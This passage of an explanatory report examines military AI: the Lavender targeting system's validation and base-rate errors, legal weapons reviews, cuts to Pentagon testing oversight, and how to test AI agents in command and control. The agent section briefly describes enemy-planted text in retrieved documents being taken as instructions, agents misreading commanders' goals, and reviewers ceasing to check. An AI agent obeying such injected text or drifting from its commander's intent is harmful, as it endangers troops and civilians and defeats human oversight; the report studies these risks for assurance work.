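Evidence from the Israeli military supports the officers' account of the technology. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, while stressing that people make the decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the army's denial of April 2024, unless the army had stopped using that system or keeps it separate from Lavender.

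The evidence on how officers used Lavender is weaker. The six sources differ about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior operatives stopped after a week or two, while another said that a few weeks into the war the tracking lists grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. Abraham's 2026 documentary *NAZA*, made with Rachel Szor, added interviews with 24 anonymous soldiers. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the soldiers discuss different subjects, so their accounts do not all corroborate one another. Abraham replied, in The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026), that the filmmakers had verified the soldiers' identities and the cases they discussed, and that Guardian editors had seen the raw material.

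### What the 90% figure measured

Abraham's sources did describe one validation exercise. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged Lavender right about the person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without further investigation.

The sample was large enough to estimate how often analysts agreed with Lavender's flags. If they agreed with 270 of 300, the rate across all flags would probably lie between 86% and 93%. To estimate how many fighters the software missed, or what share of Gaza's civilians it flagged, they would also have had to sample people it had not flagged.

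They also checked for affiliation, which is broader than the legal category of lawful target. Under the IDF's rules, a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group or directly participates in hostilities. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry may be affiliated with Hamas and still be a civilian.

If 10% of 37,000 flags were wrong, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. That figure assumes the error rate stayed constant as the list changed. The senior officer said the total depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", and that on days without enough targets his unit attacked at a lower threshold. He said a broader definition added police officers and civil defence staff.

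The IDF says its tools make analysis more accurate. "If anything, these tools have minimized collateral damage", it said in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post. This could be true of a particular strike if the tools helped an analyst find a relevant report he would otherwise have missed. Outsiders would need error rates with and without the tools to test the IDF's claim. But the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants a moratorium on military AI until better evidence exists, notes that nobody has published evaluations of Lavender or Gospel.

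### Why accuracy depends on the base rate

In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 people, 20,000 are fighters. A classifier correctly flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Fighters | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 67,000 flags, or about 27%, are correct. The classifier's makers could still truthfully call it 95% accurate because it has sorted 949,000 people correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

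The reason is the low base rate, the share of fighters in the population. If b is the base rate, s the share of fighters caught and f the share of others wrongly flagged, then

share of flags that are right = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

If half of a group of 1,000 men were fighters, the same software would correctly flag 450 fighters and wrongly flag 25 other men, so 95% of its flags would be right. A test on a group with many fighters is therefore a poor guide to how the software will perform on a whole population.

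For 90% of flags to be right in the population of a million, the classifier could wrongly flag only 2,000 people, or 0.2% of the non-fighters. Suppose it achieves this, and officers who need more targets then lower the threshold. It now flags 95% of fighters and 1% of everyone else. Overall, 66% of its flags are right, but only 1,000 of the 8,800 people added by the change, or 11%, are fighters. Officers who still assumed that 90% of flags were right would mistake most of the newly flagged people for fighters.

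Whether such error rates are acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. Even the first classifier is useful to an analyst deciding which files to open, since 27% of the people it flags are fighters, compared with 2% of the population. A false flag then wastes some hours of the analyst's time, but if a flag leads to a bomb, a false one can kill a civilian and his family. Missing a fighter is also dangerous, because he may go on to kill soldiers or civilians, but the military can send his file to an analyst without bombing the other people on the list.

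A quick check for a man's voice would remove women who had been wrongly flagged, but not civilian men. If women made up half of the first classifier's false flags, the check would remove 24,500 flags, and 42% of those remaining would be correct. The senior officer told Abraham that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else, and any man using that phone would pass the check.

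The sample also covered only the first step towards a strike. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software identifies the right man 90% of the time, that he has the tracked phone 90% of the time, and that the phone's location is right 90% of the time. If these errors are independent, 73% of strikes would hit the intended man (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Human Rights Watch considers phone location alone too inaccurate for precise attacks, and notes that people in a war often change phones.

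### How the number of targets affected checking

Israel built these systems to produce targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview quoted by +972 Magazine that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that its new system generated 100 a day in 2021. By its own figures, the army struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, about 430 a day. In the 2014 war, it struck an average of at most 122 a day.

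Commanders and politicians wanted such numbers. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, in which the prime minister asked why the air force had not hit 5,000 targets and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. A member of the army's target unit told +972 Magazine that his colleagues worked from a checklist, had no time to examine a target deeply, and felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. That measure gives an analyst less credit for rejecting a doubtful name than for approving it.

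If checking each of the 37,000 files took an hour, 100 analysts working 12 hours a day would need about a month. At 20 seconds a file, one analyst working the same hours could finish in about 17 days. The army's target unit had hundreds of members, so it may have been able to check the files more fully, but this would have taken longer than commanders wanted and left less time for other work.

The volume of recommendations also made reviewers less alert. According to the senior officer, they at first looked for signs that the software had mistaken one person for another, but came to rely on it once it seemed to be right most of the time. This is the same automation bias that affected Patriot crews. The officer still defended the practice, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger may well have impaired people's judgement,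 which is a reason to measure the reviewers' errors as well as the software's.

Testers could have done so by mixing files of known civilians in with the flagged ones and counting how many the reviewers rejected. If reviewers approved them all, the human check was adding nothing. In a statement quoted in Northeast Herald's *Lavender and Gospel*, the IDF described a different standard for Gospel, a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Such a match is useful evidence only if the person identifies the object before seeing the recommendation, because otherwise a reviewer who approves everything would produce a perfect match.

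Reviewing targets one at a time can also obscure how many errors an army will make in total. If each target has a 10% chance of being wrongly identified, a lawyer reviewing one file sees someone who is probably a fighter, but an army that attacks 1,000 such people can expect about 100 of them to be the wrong person. Ben Daniel, whose essay accuses Israel of genocide, argues that examining attacks individually reveals almost nothing about the total result. Error rates cannot settle his wider accusation, which concerns intent, but the statistical point holds for any army that approves targets in large numbers.

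### Does recommendation software need a legal review?

Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires legal weapons reviews. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that this duty arguably binds all states as customary law, but they acknowledge that scholars disagree. Zena Assaad teaches engineering at the Australian National University, and Jessica Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht University.

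Even for states that accept the duty to review new weapons, it is uncertain whether decision-support software counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. Lavender does not injure anyone by itself. Human Rights Watch, a severe critic of the system, says it is neither a weapon nor an autonomous weapon system, because it supplies information and people decide separately whether to attack. On a narrow reading of the duty, lawyers would review the bomb and perhaps the aircraft, but not the software used to choose the target.

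A good argument supports a broader reading. The international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), says that Lavender is an early part of the kill chain and that its results end up in the attack schedules of aircraft, artillery and ground troops. If armed forces regularly use such scores to choose whom to attack, the practice looks like a method of warfare. A narrow reading would also let armed forces avoid review by moving target selection out of a missile and into a separate program.

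The objection is that almost any software can inform an attack. If lawyers had to review every map, phone directory and spreadsheet, they would have little time for the dangerous systems. A reasonable rule would limit review to software that ranks or nominates particular people or objects for attack. Lavender would need review if the officers' account is right, but might not if the IDF's is, since a database that only helps an analyst search is closer to a filing system. The legal answer depends partly on disputed facts about how Lavender is used, and could change as soon as commanders told analysts to stop checking.

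Other rules apply whatever the answer. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify their targets and, in case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian. The treaty sets no percentage for doubt, so a score of 90 cannot by itself determine whether doubt exists. These duties apply at the time of an attack, when an officer can hardly start measuring the software's error rate, but a review beforehand would give someone a reason to measure it.

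### Could such systems pass a review and still do unlawful harm?

Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and Gospel could, in principle, meet the formal criteria of an Article 36 review. They think the main problem is how militaries use such systems, because large volumes of recommendations change the speed and scale of attacks.

The officers' account fits this argument. The army first used Lavender as an aid, then told officers to treat its results almost as orders. It decided to attack junior operatives at home, and its staff sometimes lowered the threshold. None of these changes required new code, so a lawyer who had approved the software as an aid for analysts would not have reviewed the way the army later used it.

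One source described a typical house as containing one operative and ten civilians. Suppose the air force bombs 100 such houses, everyone inside dies, and 90% of the targets are correctly identified. The strikes would kill 90 operatives and 1,010 civilians. With perfect identification, they would kill 100 operatives and 1,000 civilians. In this example, almost all the civilian deaths follow from the decision to attack men at home with their families, and testing Lavender's accuracy would not assess that decision.

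But the argument applies mainly to reviews that examine a tool by itself. Lawyers who also reviewed the method would ask how long officers spend on each file, what happens when the threshold changes and where the strikes take place. Assaad and Dorsey want these broader reviews, repeated as a system changes. Such reviews would still depend on honest answers about practice and on commanders accepting unfavourable results.

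Policy, as well as software, contributed to the scale of the bombing. By the army's count, it struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, well before Lavender's lists were reportedly approved. Half were what it called "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Gospel may have supplied some of them, but bombing such buildings was a policy that better software would not have reversed.

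Assaad and Dorsey also claim that militaries are building these systems outside normal systems engineering, the discipline of setting requirements for a complex system, designing and testing it against them, and managing it until it leaves service. They would build legal duties into each stage. Planners would identify the duties, designers would make the system's reasoning open to inspection, developers would test it for its actual purpose, and commanders would train operators in their legal responsibility. They think militaries neglect these steps largely because Silicon Valley's culture of moving fast has spread to military procurement.

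The evidence for this claim is weaker for Lavender. The IDF's development records are secret, and Abraham's source described a military data science team training the system, so commercial culture is not an obvious explanation. The staff also did some validation, but the officers describe an incomplete process in which the army checked a sample of flags once, after the war had begun, and then kept changing the threshold. Good practice would have been to set a maximum rate of false flags in advance and check a new sample after each change. If each file took an hour, 100 analysts could have checked 300 files in three hours.

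Systems engineering would not solve everything, and Assaad and Dorsey doubt that safeguards for proportionality can be built into software at all. The figures people use to judge proportionality can also be wrong. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake in the code of its evacuation website. The data seemed to relate to estimates of civilian harm and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, although Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military had used them. A commander could follow every step of the procedure and still approve a strike on a crowded block because outdated figures showed it as nearly empty.

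## The Pentagon's testing offices and the order to field AI faster

In 1983 Congress created an independent office to judge whether new weapons would work in combat. American rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed its tests, according to a letter from Senator Warren and other lawmakers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The office's head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports to the defense secretary and Congress rather than to the services that buy the weapons.

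The services run the tests themselves. The director approves the operational test plans of major programmes and monitors live-fire tests, which show how well a weapon destroys its targets and survives being hit. The director's staff, called action officers, each follow several programmes, examine the test plans and assess whether the trials were realistic enough.

### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that was redundant or not required by law. He wrote that such functions kept the department from getting the best systems to troops quickly, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

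The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Only 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The new limit left room for 28% of those employees. By September 2025 the limit had risen to 45 posts, Military Times (2026) reports. These figures do not include military staff.

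In June 2026, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining officers took on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They told GAO that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that cut drones' links in Ukraine.

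The cuts were uneven. By January 2026, the land warfare section had kept 5 of its 19 posts, while the cyber section had kept 9 of its 10, according to GAO. Hegseth's reorganisation also closed a directorate whose work included emerging technologies.

Hegseth had ended all contractor support within seven days. One contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the Pentagon's raw test data, so action officers lost access to the data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for work on classified programmes.

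The office's deputy directors had ranked roughly level with two-star generals. After the order, lower-ranking action officers did the deputies' jobs in addition to their own. GAO found that the deputies' rank had helped the office deal with the services as an equal.

### Fewer programmes under oversight

The number of programmes the office oversaw fell by 35%, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. A lack of staff may have contributed, but some programmes had also finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office had decided that some no longer needed oversight. The office could have made that last decision because it was short of staff, and the lawmakers have asked Hegseth what part the cuts played.

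Even with the shorter list, there was more work per post. Before the order, there were about 2.1 programmes for each authorised civilian post (265 / 126). With 173 programmes and 45 posts, there were about 3.8 per post. The real increase in workload was probably larger, because the office had also lost its contractors.

The office covers even less of the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast pathway that lets the services build prototypes and field weapons without many of the usual steps. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, or 14%, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers fear that the services could choose the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but GAO did not report that any service had done so. The low coverage can't be attributed to Hegseth's order without knowing how many of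 these efforts the office oversaw before it. The law does not explicitly require the office to oversee this pathway, and GAO suggested that Congress consider changing that.

GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls comes largely from action officers, who have an interest in their office's survival. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk rather than a confirmed case of a hidden fault reaching troops. But a confirmed case would be hard to find so soon, because testers cannot document faults in weapons they never examine, and some faults, like those in Patriot, only become obvious in a war.

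In a statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations law, Congress gave the office 60 days to report how the reorganisation had affected its testing work. By May 2026 the office had not submitted the report, although it was analysing its staff and workload.

### Why new weapons take so long

Hegseth is right that the Pentagon is slow. Its 79 major weapon programmes were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025). The average was 10 years in 2019, and it rose even though the Pentagon had since rewritten its purchasing rules to make programmes faster.

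Programme offices often cite problems found in testing as a reason for delay. GAO thinks testing usually only reveals problems that began earlier. It says a programme starts with optimistic assumptions about what the weapon will do, how much it will cost and how well it will perform in tests. Years later, a test shows that the assumptions were wrong, and the programme needs more time and money. If GAO is right, removing the test would shorten the planned schedule but leave the fault in the weapon.

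GAO recommends involving testers from the start, testing in short cycles, using detailed digital models of the weapon and asking users for feedback throughout. It found that Pentagon policies reflected some of these practices for software and urgent purchases, but largely did not for major programmes and the fast pathway, which account for most spending on weapons. Officials from nearly half of the eight programmes GAO examined said they had not asked testers for advice when writing the acquisition strategy, the plan for buying and developing the weapon.

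This omission can delay testing. Air Force testers said they had sometimes needed an extra year of negotiation to get models and data from a contractor. If the original contract had included access, testers could have started earlier without lowering any standard. The Air Force Test Center had also tended to withhold findings from programmes until officials signed the final report, so engineers had to wait to learn about faults that testers had already found. Navy testers said programme managers had little incentive to contact them early, and that many put off testing while they worked on other problems.

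GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In August 2026 the lawmakers wrote that the Pentagon had addressed none of the 13. GAO drafted its review before Hegseth announced a wider reform of weapons purchasing in November 2025, so it did not assess that reform, which included orders to modernise test facilities and reduce test oversight.

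### A 30-day target for new models

Hegseth applied the same approach to AI in the strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wants the military to become an "AI-first" force and lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, along with slow contracting, hiring and security approvals. The strategy lets a monthly Barrier Removal Board waive any requirement not in statute. It also requires the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models.

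The board cannot waive the director's duty to approve operational test plans for major programmes, because that duty is set by statute. But Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive some of the directive's testing requirements for autonomous weapons. Hegseth does not mention the directive, however, or name the test rules he wants to relax.

Some of the barriers should be removed. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. By then, the supplier may have replaced the AI model several times. The site's commentary supports rapid adoption and calls the removal of such barriers long overdue, but it argues that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts.

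How much testers can do in 30 days depends on the kind of test. A computer can put thousands of questions to a new model in a few hours and compare its answers with those of the old one. Finding out whether a tired staff officer will notice a wrong answer takes much longer. Five teams each running two realistic planning exercises a day for 30 days would complete 300, just enough to show a failure rate below 1% if none of them produces a failure. That would cover one model and one task, with no time to correct a fault and test again.

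The number of suppliers adds to the work of testing. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies authorised to provide advanced models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each company released a new model every four months, the department would receive 24 a year, or about one every 15 days. War on the Rocks reports that the department still relies on the suppliers' own benchmarks.

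The 30-day target applies to AI models in general, whether clerks use them to draft letters or planners use them to compare targets. A clerk can usually correct a bad letter before sending it, so the department could reasonably give clerks a new model after a short automated check. But planners need evidence about the whole process, including the people who act on the output.

Under Hegseth's strategy, teams give AI to operators, gather feedback within days and release updates. This resembles the short cycles and regular user feedback that GAO recommends, and it could reveal problems that laboratory tests would miss. The main difference is that GAO also wants testers involved from the beginning, whereas Hegseth emphasizes removing obstacles.

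Like Patriot's questionnaires, user feedback can't reveal wrong answers that users believed. The strategy calls for measuring how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects their missions, and it bases future funding mainly on the last two. A planning tool that gives fluent but wrong advice could score well on usage for months. A count of serious errors, checked by someone other than the tool's developers, would help correct for this.

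The strategy also set up seven "pace-setting projects", including one on AI agents for planning and battle management. Their first demonstrations were due by July 2026. War on the Rocks wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status.

### Who is responsible for assurance

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, which also ordered the update to Directive 3000.09, calls for both speed and assurance. According to War on the Rocks, assurance is one of the memorandum's four pillars and means making AI "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and ensuring it follows law and policy. The memorandum also calls for standard test methods and a reserve of outside technical experts. But it repeats the demand to deploy new models within about a month, and it does not put an office in charge of assurance or direct money to that work.

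The operational test office could take on the work, but it has lost most of its civilian posts and its methods do not suit general-purpose models that change every few months. The other candidate is the Responsible AI Division, a small unit in the Pentagon's AI office. "Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO reviewed this work in October 2026.

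According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and in 2022 listed 64 actions for putting them into practice. As of April 2026, 29 of these actions (45%) were unfinished, Military Times (2026) reports. The division had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. A council meant to help different parts of the Pentagon solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter.

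GAO also surveyed officials on 10 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, KJZZ reported, which at least shows that those teams had looked for risks. More worryingly, four officials said their project's requirements did not match the responsible AI principles. A system that confuses its operators can still pass verification if nobody has written a requirement that they be able to understand its recommendations.

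Ten projects are too few for a reliable estimate across the department, which had 378 reported uses of AI in February. Even if GAO had chosen the 10 at random, a result of four out of 10 would give a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74% for the department as a whole. The teams on early-stage projects could still change their requirements. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the principles are guidance rather than binding rules.

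The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, but had done neither by 22 October. On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains that Trump had ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. The office's programmes continue as before, and under Marine Corps guidance the new term does not alter the rules on responsible use.

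An earlier change matters more for assurance. Since August 2025, the head of the AI office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, instead of to the deputy secretary. Michael's office oversees developmental testing across the department. Under the January strategy, he also runs the Barrier Removal Board and receives monthly reports on how fast projects are moving. He is responsible both for accelerating AI and for some of the tests that might slow it down. This arrangement could work well if he uses his authority to involve testers early. But if a project is late and its test results are doubtful, he has reasons both to stop it and to continue it. The operational test director has no such conflict, which makes the loss of staff in that office more serious.

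### When delay costs lives

Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon would accept a greater chance of buying something that fails or wastes money to reduce the danger to troops who must fight with old equipment because replacements are late. In the January strategy, he adds that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users want.

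The argument is sound as far as it goes, because a test that delays a useful weapon can cost lives. Let b be the number of lives the weapon saves each month, t the number of months the test adds, p the chance that the test reveals a dangerous fault, and h the number of people the fault would otherwise kill before someone corrected it. The test saves lives on balance if

p × h > b × t

Suppose a new counter-drone gun would save five soldiers a month and a test would take two months. During that delay, 10 soldiers would die whom the gun would have saved. If the test has a 10% chance of revealing a dangerous fault, it is worth doing only if that fault would kill more than 100 people. A two-week test with the same chance of finding the fault would be worth doing if the fault would kill more than 25. Shortening a test without making it less informative therefore justifies testing for less deadly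 faults, which is a reason to give testers data, models and staff.

b can be large for an army under attack, as it is for Ukraine's jam-resistant drones. In peacetime, a two-month delay causes deaths only if a war starts before the weapon arrives or the delay makes an enemy more likely to attack. Two months is 1.4% of 12 years, and GAO's findings suggest that much of the trouble begins before testing. Hegseth could reply that many small delays add up to 12 years. That reply is more persuasive for AI models, because a supplier might replace a model during a two-month test.

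The harder problem is that nobody knows b without evidence. Hegseth's argument depends on the new system being better than what troops already have, which is one of the things an operational test is supposed to establish. The HX-2, for example, did far worse in Ukraine than in its earlier trials. Fielding such a drone sooner might still help troops, but a commander who had planned around the trial results would have expected far too much of it.

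The calculation also depends on whose deaths count. The value of h has to include the deaths of friendly pilots, as in the Patriot shootdowns, and of civilians wrongly identified as targets, as well as those of the weapon's own operators. A faster targeting program might protect soldiers while increasing the danger to everyone else. Hegseth does not mention civilians when he compares acquisition risk with operational risk.

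Untested software can also slow adoption if users stop trusting it. War on the Rocks argues that operators will work around systems whose failures nobody has identified. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI gives a similar reason for assurance: people adopt technology faster when they have less cause to hesitate. But trust is a poor measure of safety, as the officers' reliance on Lavender suggests.

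Hegseth's strategy does address one cause of slow testing, the difficulty of getting data. He said in January that "data hoarding is now a national security risk", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy requires the services to list the data they hold and justify any refusal to share it with the AI office. If testers get the same access as developers, they could build realistic tests sooner. The order would not help with models and data that belong to a contractor, as in the Air Force's year-long negotiations.

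### Anduril's drone boats

Under the January strategy, failure is supposed to help project teams learn faster. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats using software from Anduril had failed during a US Navy exercise off California that May. Sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life. Anduril acknowledged that it often fails in tests, but said that this is normal in weapons development and that the incidents revealed no fundamental flaws in its technology.

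Anduril is right that a failed test isn't necessarily bad news. If a boat breaks down in an exercise, engineers can examine it before a crew depends on it in battle. The agents on the X-62A improved because pilots objected to the way they flew, and a company that never reports a failure may be running easy tests. But the X-62A also had a safety pilot and automatic limits. The sailors' warning suggests that the boat exercise protected people less well, and learning something useful from a failure does not excuse weaker protection.

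Finding a failure is also useful only if someone then shows that the fault is fixed. Suppose a software fault stops one boat in 10, and engineers write a correction. Ten runs without a failure would prove little, because the boats would have a 35% chance of achieving that even without the correction. It would take 29 such runs to bring that chance below 5%. If the Navy sent the boats to operational units before such a retest, it would be fielding them too early, even if the original exercise was good.

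Ukrainian crews discovered the problems with Anduril's Altius drones in combat. The faults may have been no worse than those in the boats, but the crews had already planned attacks around the drones. An army at war sometimes has to accept discovering faults this way, as long as commanders know how little evidence they have and can stop using the weapon.

The public learned about the boats from a newspaper. The operational test office used to publish unclassified annual reports on the programmes on its oversight list, including which weapons had failed and what still needed fixing. According to the lawmakers' letter, the Pentagon had removed all of these reports from the office's website by 31 July 2026.

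## AI agents in military command and control

In June 2026, the Pentagon announced that AI agents would help commanders choose targets, which gave testers who were struggling to keep up with new AI models a harder task. Command and control is the work of directing forces. A commander sets the aim, and a staff gathers information, drafts plans and adjusts them as the situation changes.

### What an agent adds to a language model

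A language model takes in and produces text. If an officer asks which bridge a convoy should use, the model can answer only from its training and what the officer has typed. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts. Tools let the model query a database, read a sensor feed or send a message. Memory stores what the model has found, sometimes from one session to the next. A control program called an orchestrator gives the model a goal, runs the tool it picks, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. The orchestrator can also delegate parts of the job to other agents.

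For the convoy, an agent might carry out a sequence of steps that no programmer wrote in advance: look up the bridges' weight limits, detect damage to one bridge in last night's drone images, have a second agent calculate the fuel for a longer route, and draft the order.

The agents in the Pentagon's Agent Network project will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The contractors include Lumbra and Palantir, whose software underlies the Pentagon's Project Maven. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting,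 and that units will share one network of agents instead of each building its own tools.

The Pentagon promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" and says Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. That would make it decision-support software, which Directive 3000.09, on a plain reading, does not cover.

Other parts of the military are adopting agents too. A task force in Army Cyber Command has planned an entire network defence team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). A Pentagon intelligence security official quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) welcomed the chance for staff to build their own agents, but said tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

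### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

Richard and colleagues, working through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, asked how much confidence existing test methods can give in such agents. They read 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a practice only if the document explained what testers examine, at what stage of the system's life and against what criterion. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test, and arrived at eight assumptions in four groups.

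They illustrate these with five scenarios, which can be combined into one imaginary headquarters. A planning agent there proposes where to send units and supplies, remembers earlier sessions, and delegates supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three subagents.

The first group concerns whether testers can specify the system in advance. Since they cannot try everything, they sort behaviour into classes and test an example of each. Suppose the agent proposes two moves, one sending a repair unit between two rear areas and the other moving the unit that screens the main attack force an hour before the attack. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who had sampled the first would count the second as covered. Testers also assume they know the system's inputs, but this agent chooses which sensors and databases to consult. A document it retrieves may contain text planted by the enemy, which a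 language model can treat as an instruction. Finally, testers assume a fixed set of connections. When an ally's planning system joins the network, the list they tested is out of date, and it may no longer be clear which country is responsible for what.

The second group of assumptions concerns stability. Testers treat repeated trials as comparable, but two staffs who give the same agent the same problem can get different plans, because a small difference in an early step changes everything after it. Testers also assume that evidence stays current until someone declares a change to the system. But each new shift inherits the agent's memory, which mixes its own guesses with real reports, so after a month the agent may behave differently even though nobody has changed its code. Finally, testers assume that the goal stays fixed. If the agent proposes diverting fuel from one brigade to another,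 the proposal looks the same whether the agent has responded sensibly to new intelligence or misread what the commander wants.

The third group contains one assumption, that testers can understand the whole system from its parts. The three subagents return a workable supply plan, a sound strike plan and a good reconnaissance plan, but each plan puts the troops in a different place. Every subagent would pass its own test, but the combined plan would fail. Human staff officers might have noticed the conflict while talking to one another, but the orchestrator has replaced those conversations.

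The last assumption is that a person can supervise the system. The agent sends the most proposals when fighting is heaviest and an officer has the least time to check each one. Approval rates rise when the agent improves, but also when officers stop checking, so a high rate is poor evidence of either.

### Why sound results can support a bad argument

Test results remain accurate for the agent that was tested, but the agent changes in use. Suppose testers give a new planning agent 299 realistic problems, drawn at random, and it handles all of them acceptably. That is good evidence that the agent, as tested, fails on fewer than 1% of such problems. Three weeks into a campaign, it has a memory full of old plans, two new data feeds and an allied subagent, so it is no longer the system that was tested.

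In an assurance case, the argument connecting the claim to the evidence can therefore fail even when the claim is clear and the evidence is accurate, and this failure is easy to overlook. Logs can show a reviewer that a drone flew with the wrong software version, but this agent's version number has not changed and its records show nothing new, so current practice gives nobody a reason to retest it.

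It is unknown how quickly test evidence becomes outdated in this way, because Richard and colleagues inferred the problem from the properties of agents and the descriptions of test methods, without testing any agents. The severity of the problem also depends on design. Operators could wipe an agent's memory every night and forbid new connections, which would restore several of the assumptions. But they would lose much of what they wanted from an agent, such as a picture of the battlefield that carries over from one shift to the next.

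### Errors over a chain of steps

An agent that works in many steps has many chances to go wrong. If a task takes 20 independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So 18% of the agent's plans would contain at least one error. For 99% of plans to be error-free, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same formula is also encouraging, because a small gain in accuracy per step lets an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent whose steps succeed 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has about the same chance of completing 693. The formula assumes that steps are independent, that the success rate stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself.

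If the steps in a 20-step task depend on one another but each still succeeds 99% of the time overall, the chance that all 20 succeed can be anywhere from 80% to 99%. It is 80% if no task ever contains more than one error. It is 99% if errors always occur together, for example because the agent misreads the map in 1% of tasks and then gets all 20 steps wrong. An agent whose errors occur together produces more flawless plans, but a commander might still prefer one that makes single errors. A staff can often repair one bad step, whereas a plan based on a misread map may be wrong throughout and yet look consistent.

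The success rate can also fall as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in, a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best model that answered without reasoning first had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. If an agent's success rate fell steadily from 99% on the first step to 95% on the twentieth, only 54% of its plans would be free of errors. Models that reason before they answer did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes, and the best one tested in 2025 could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

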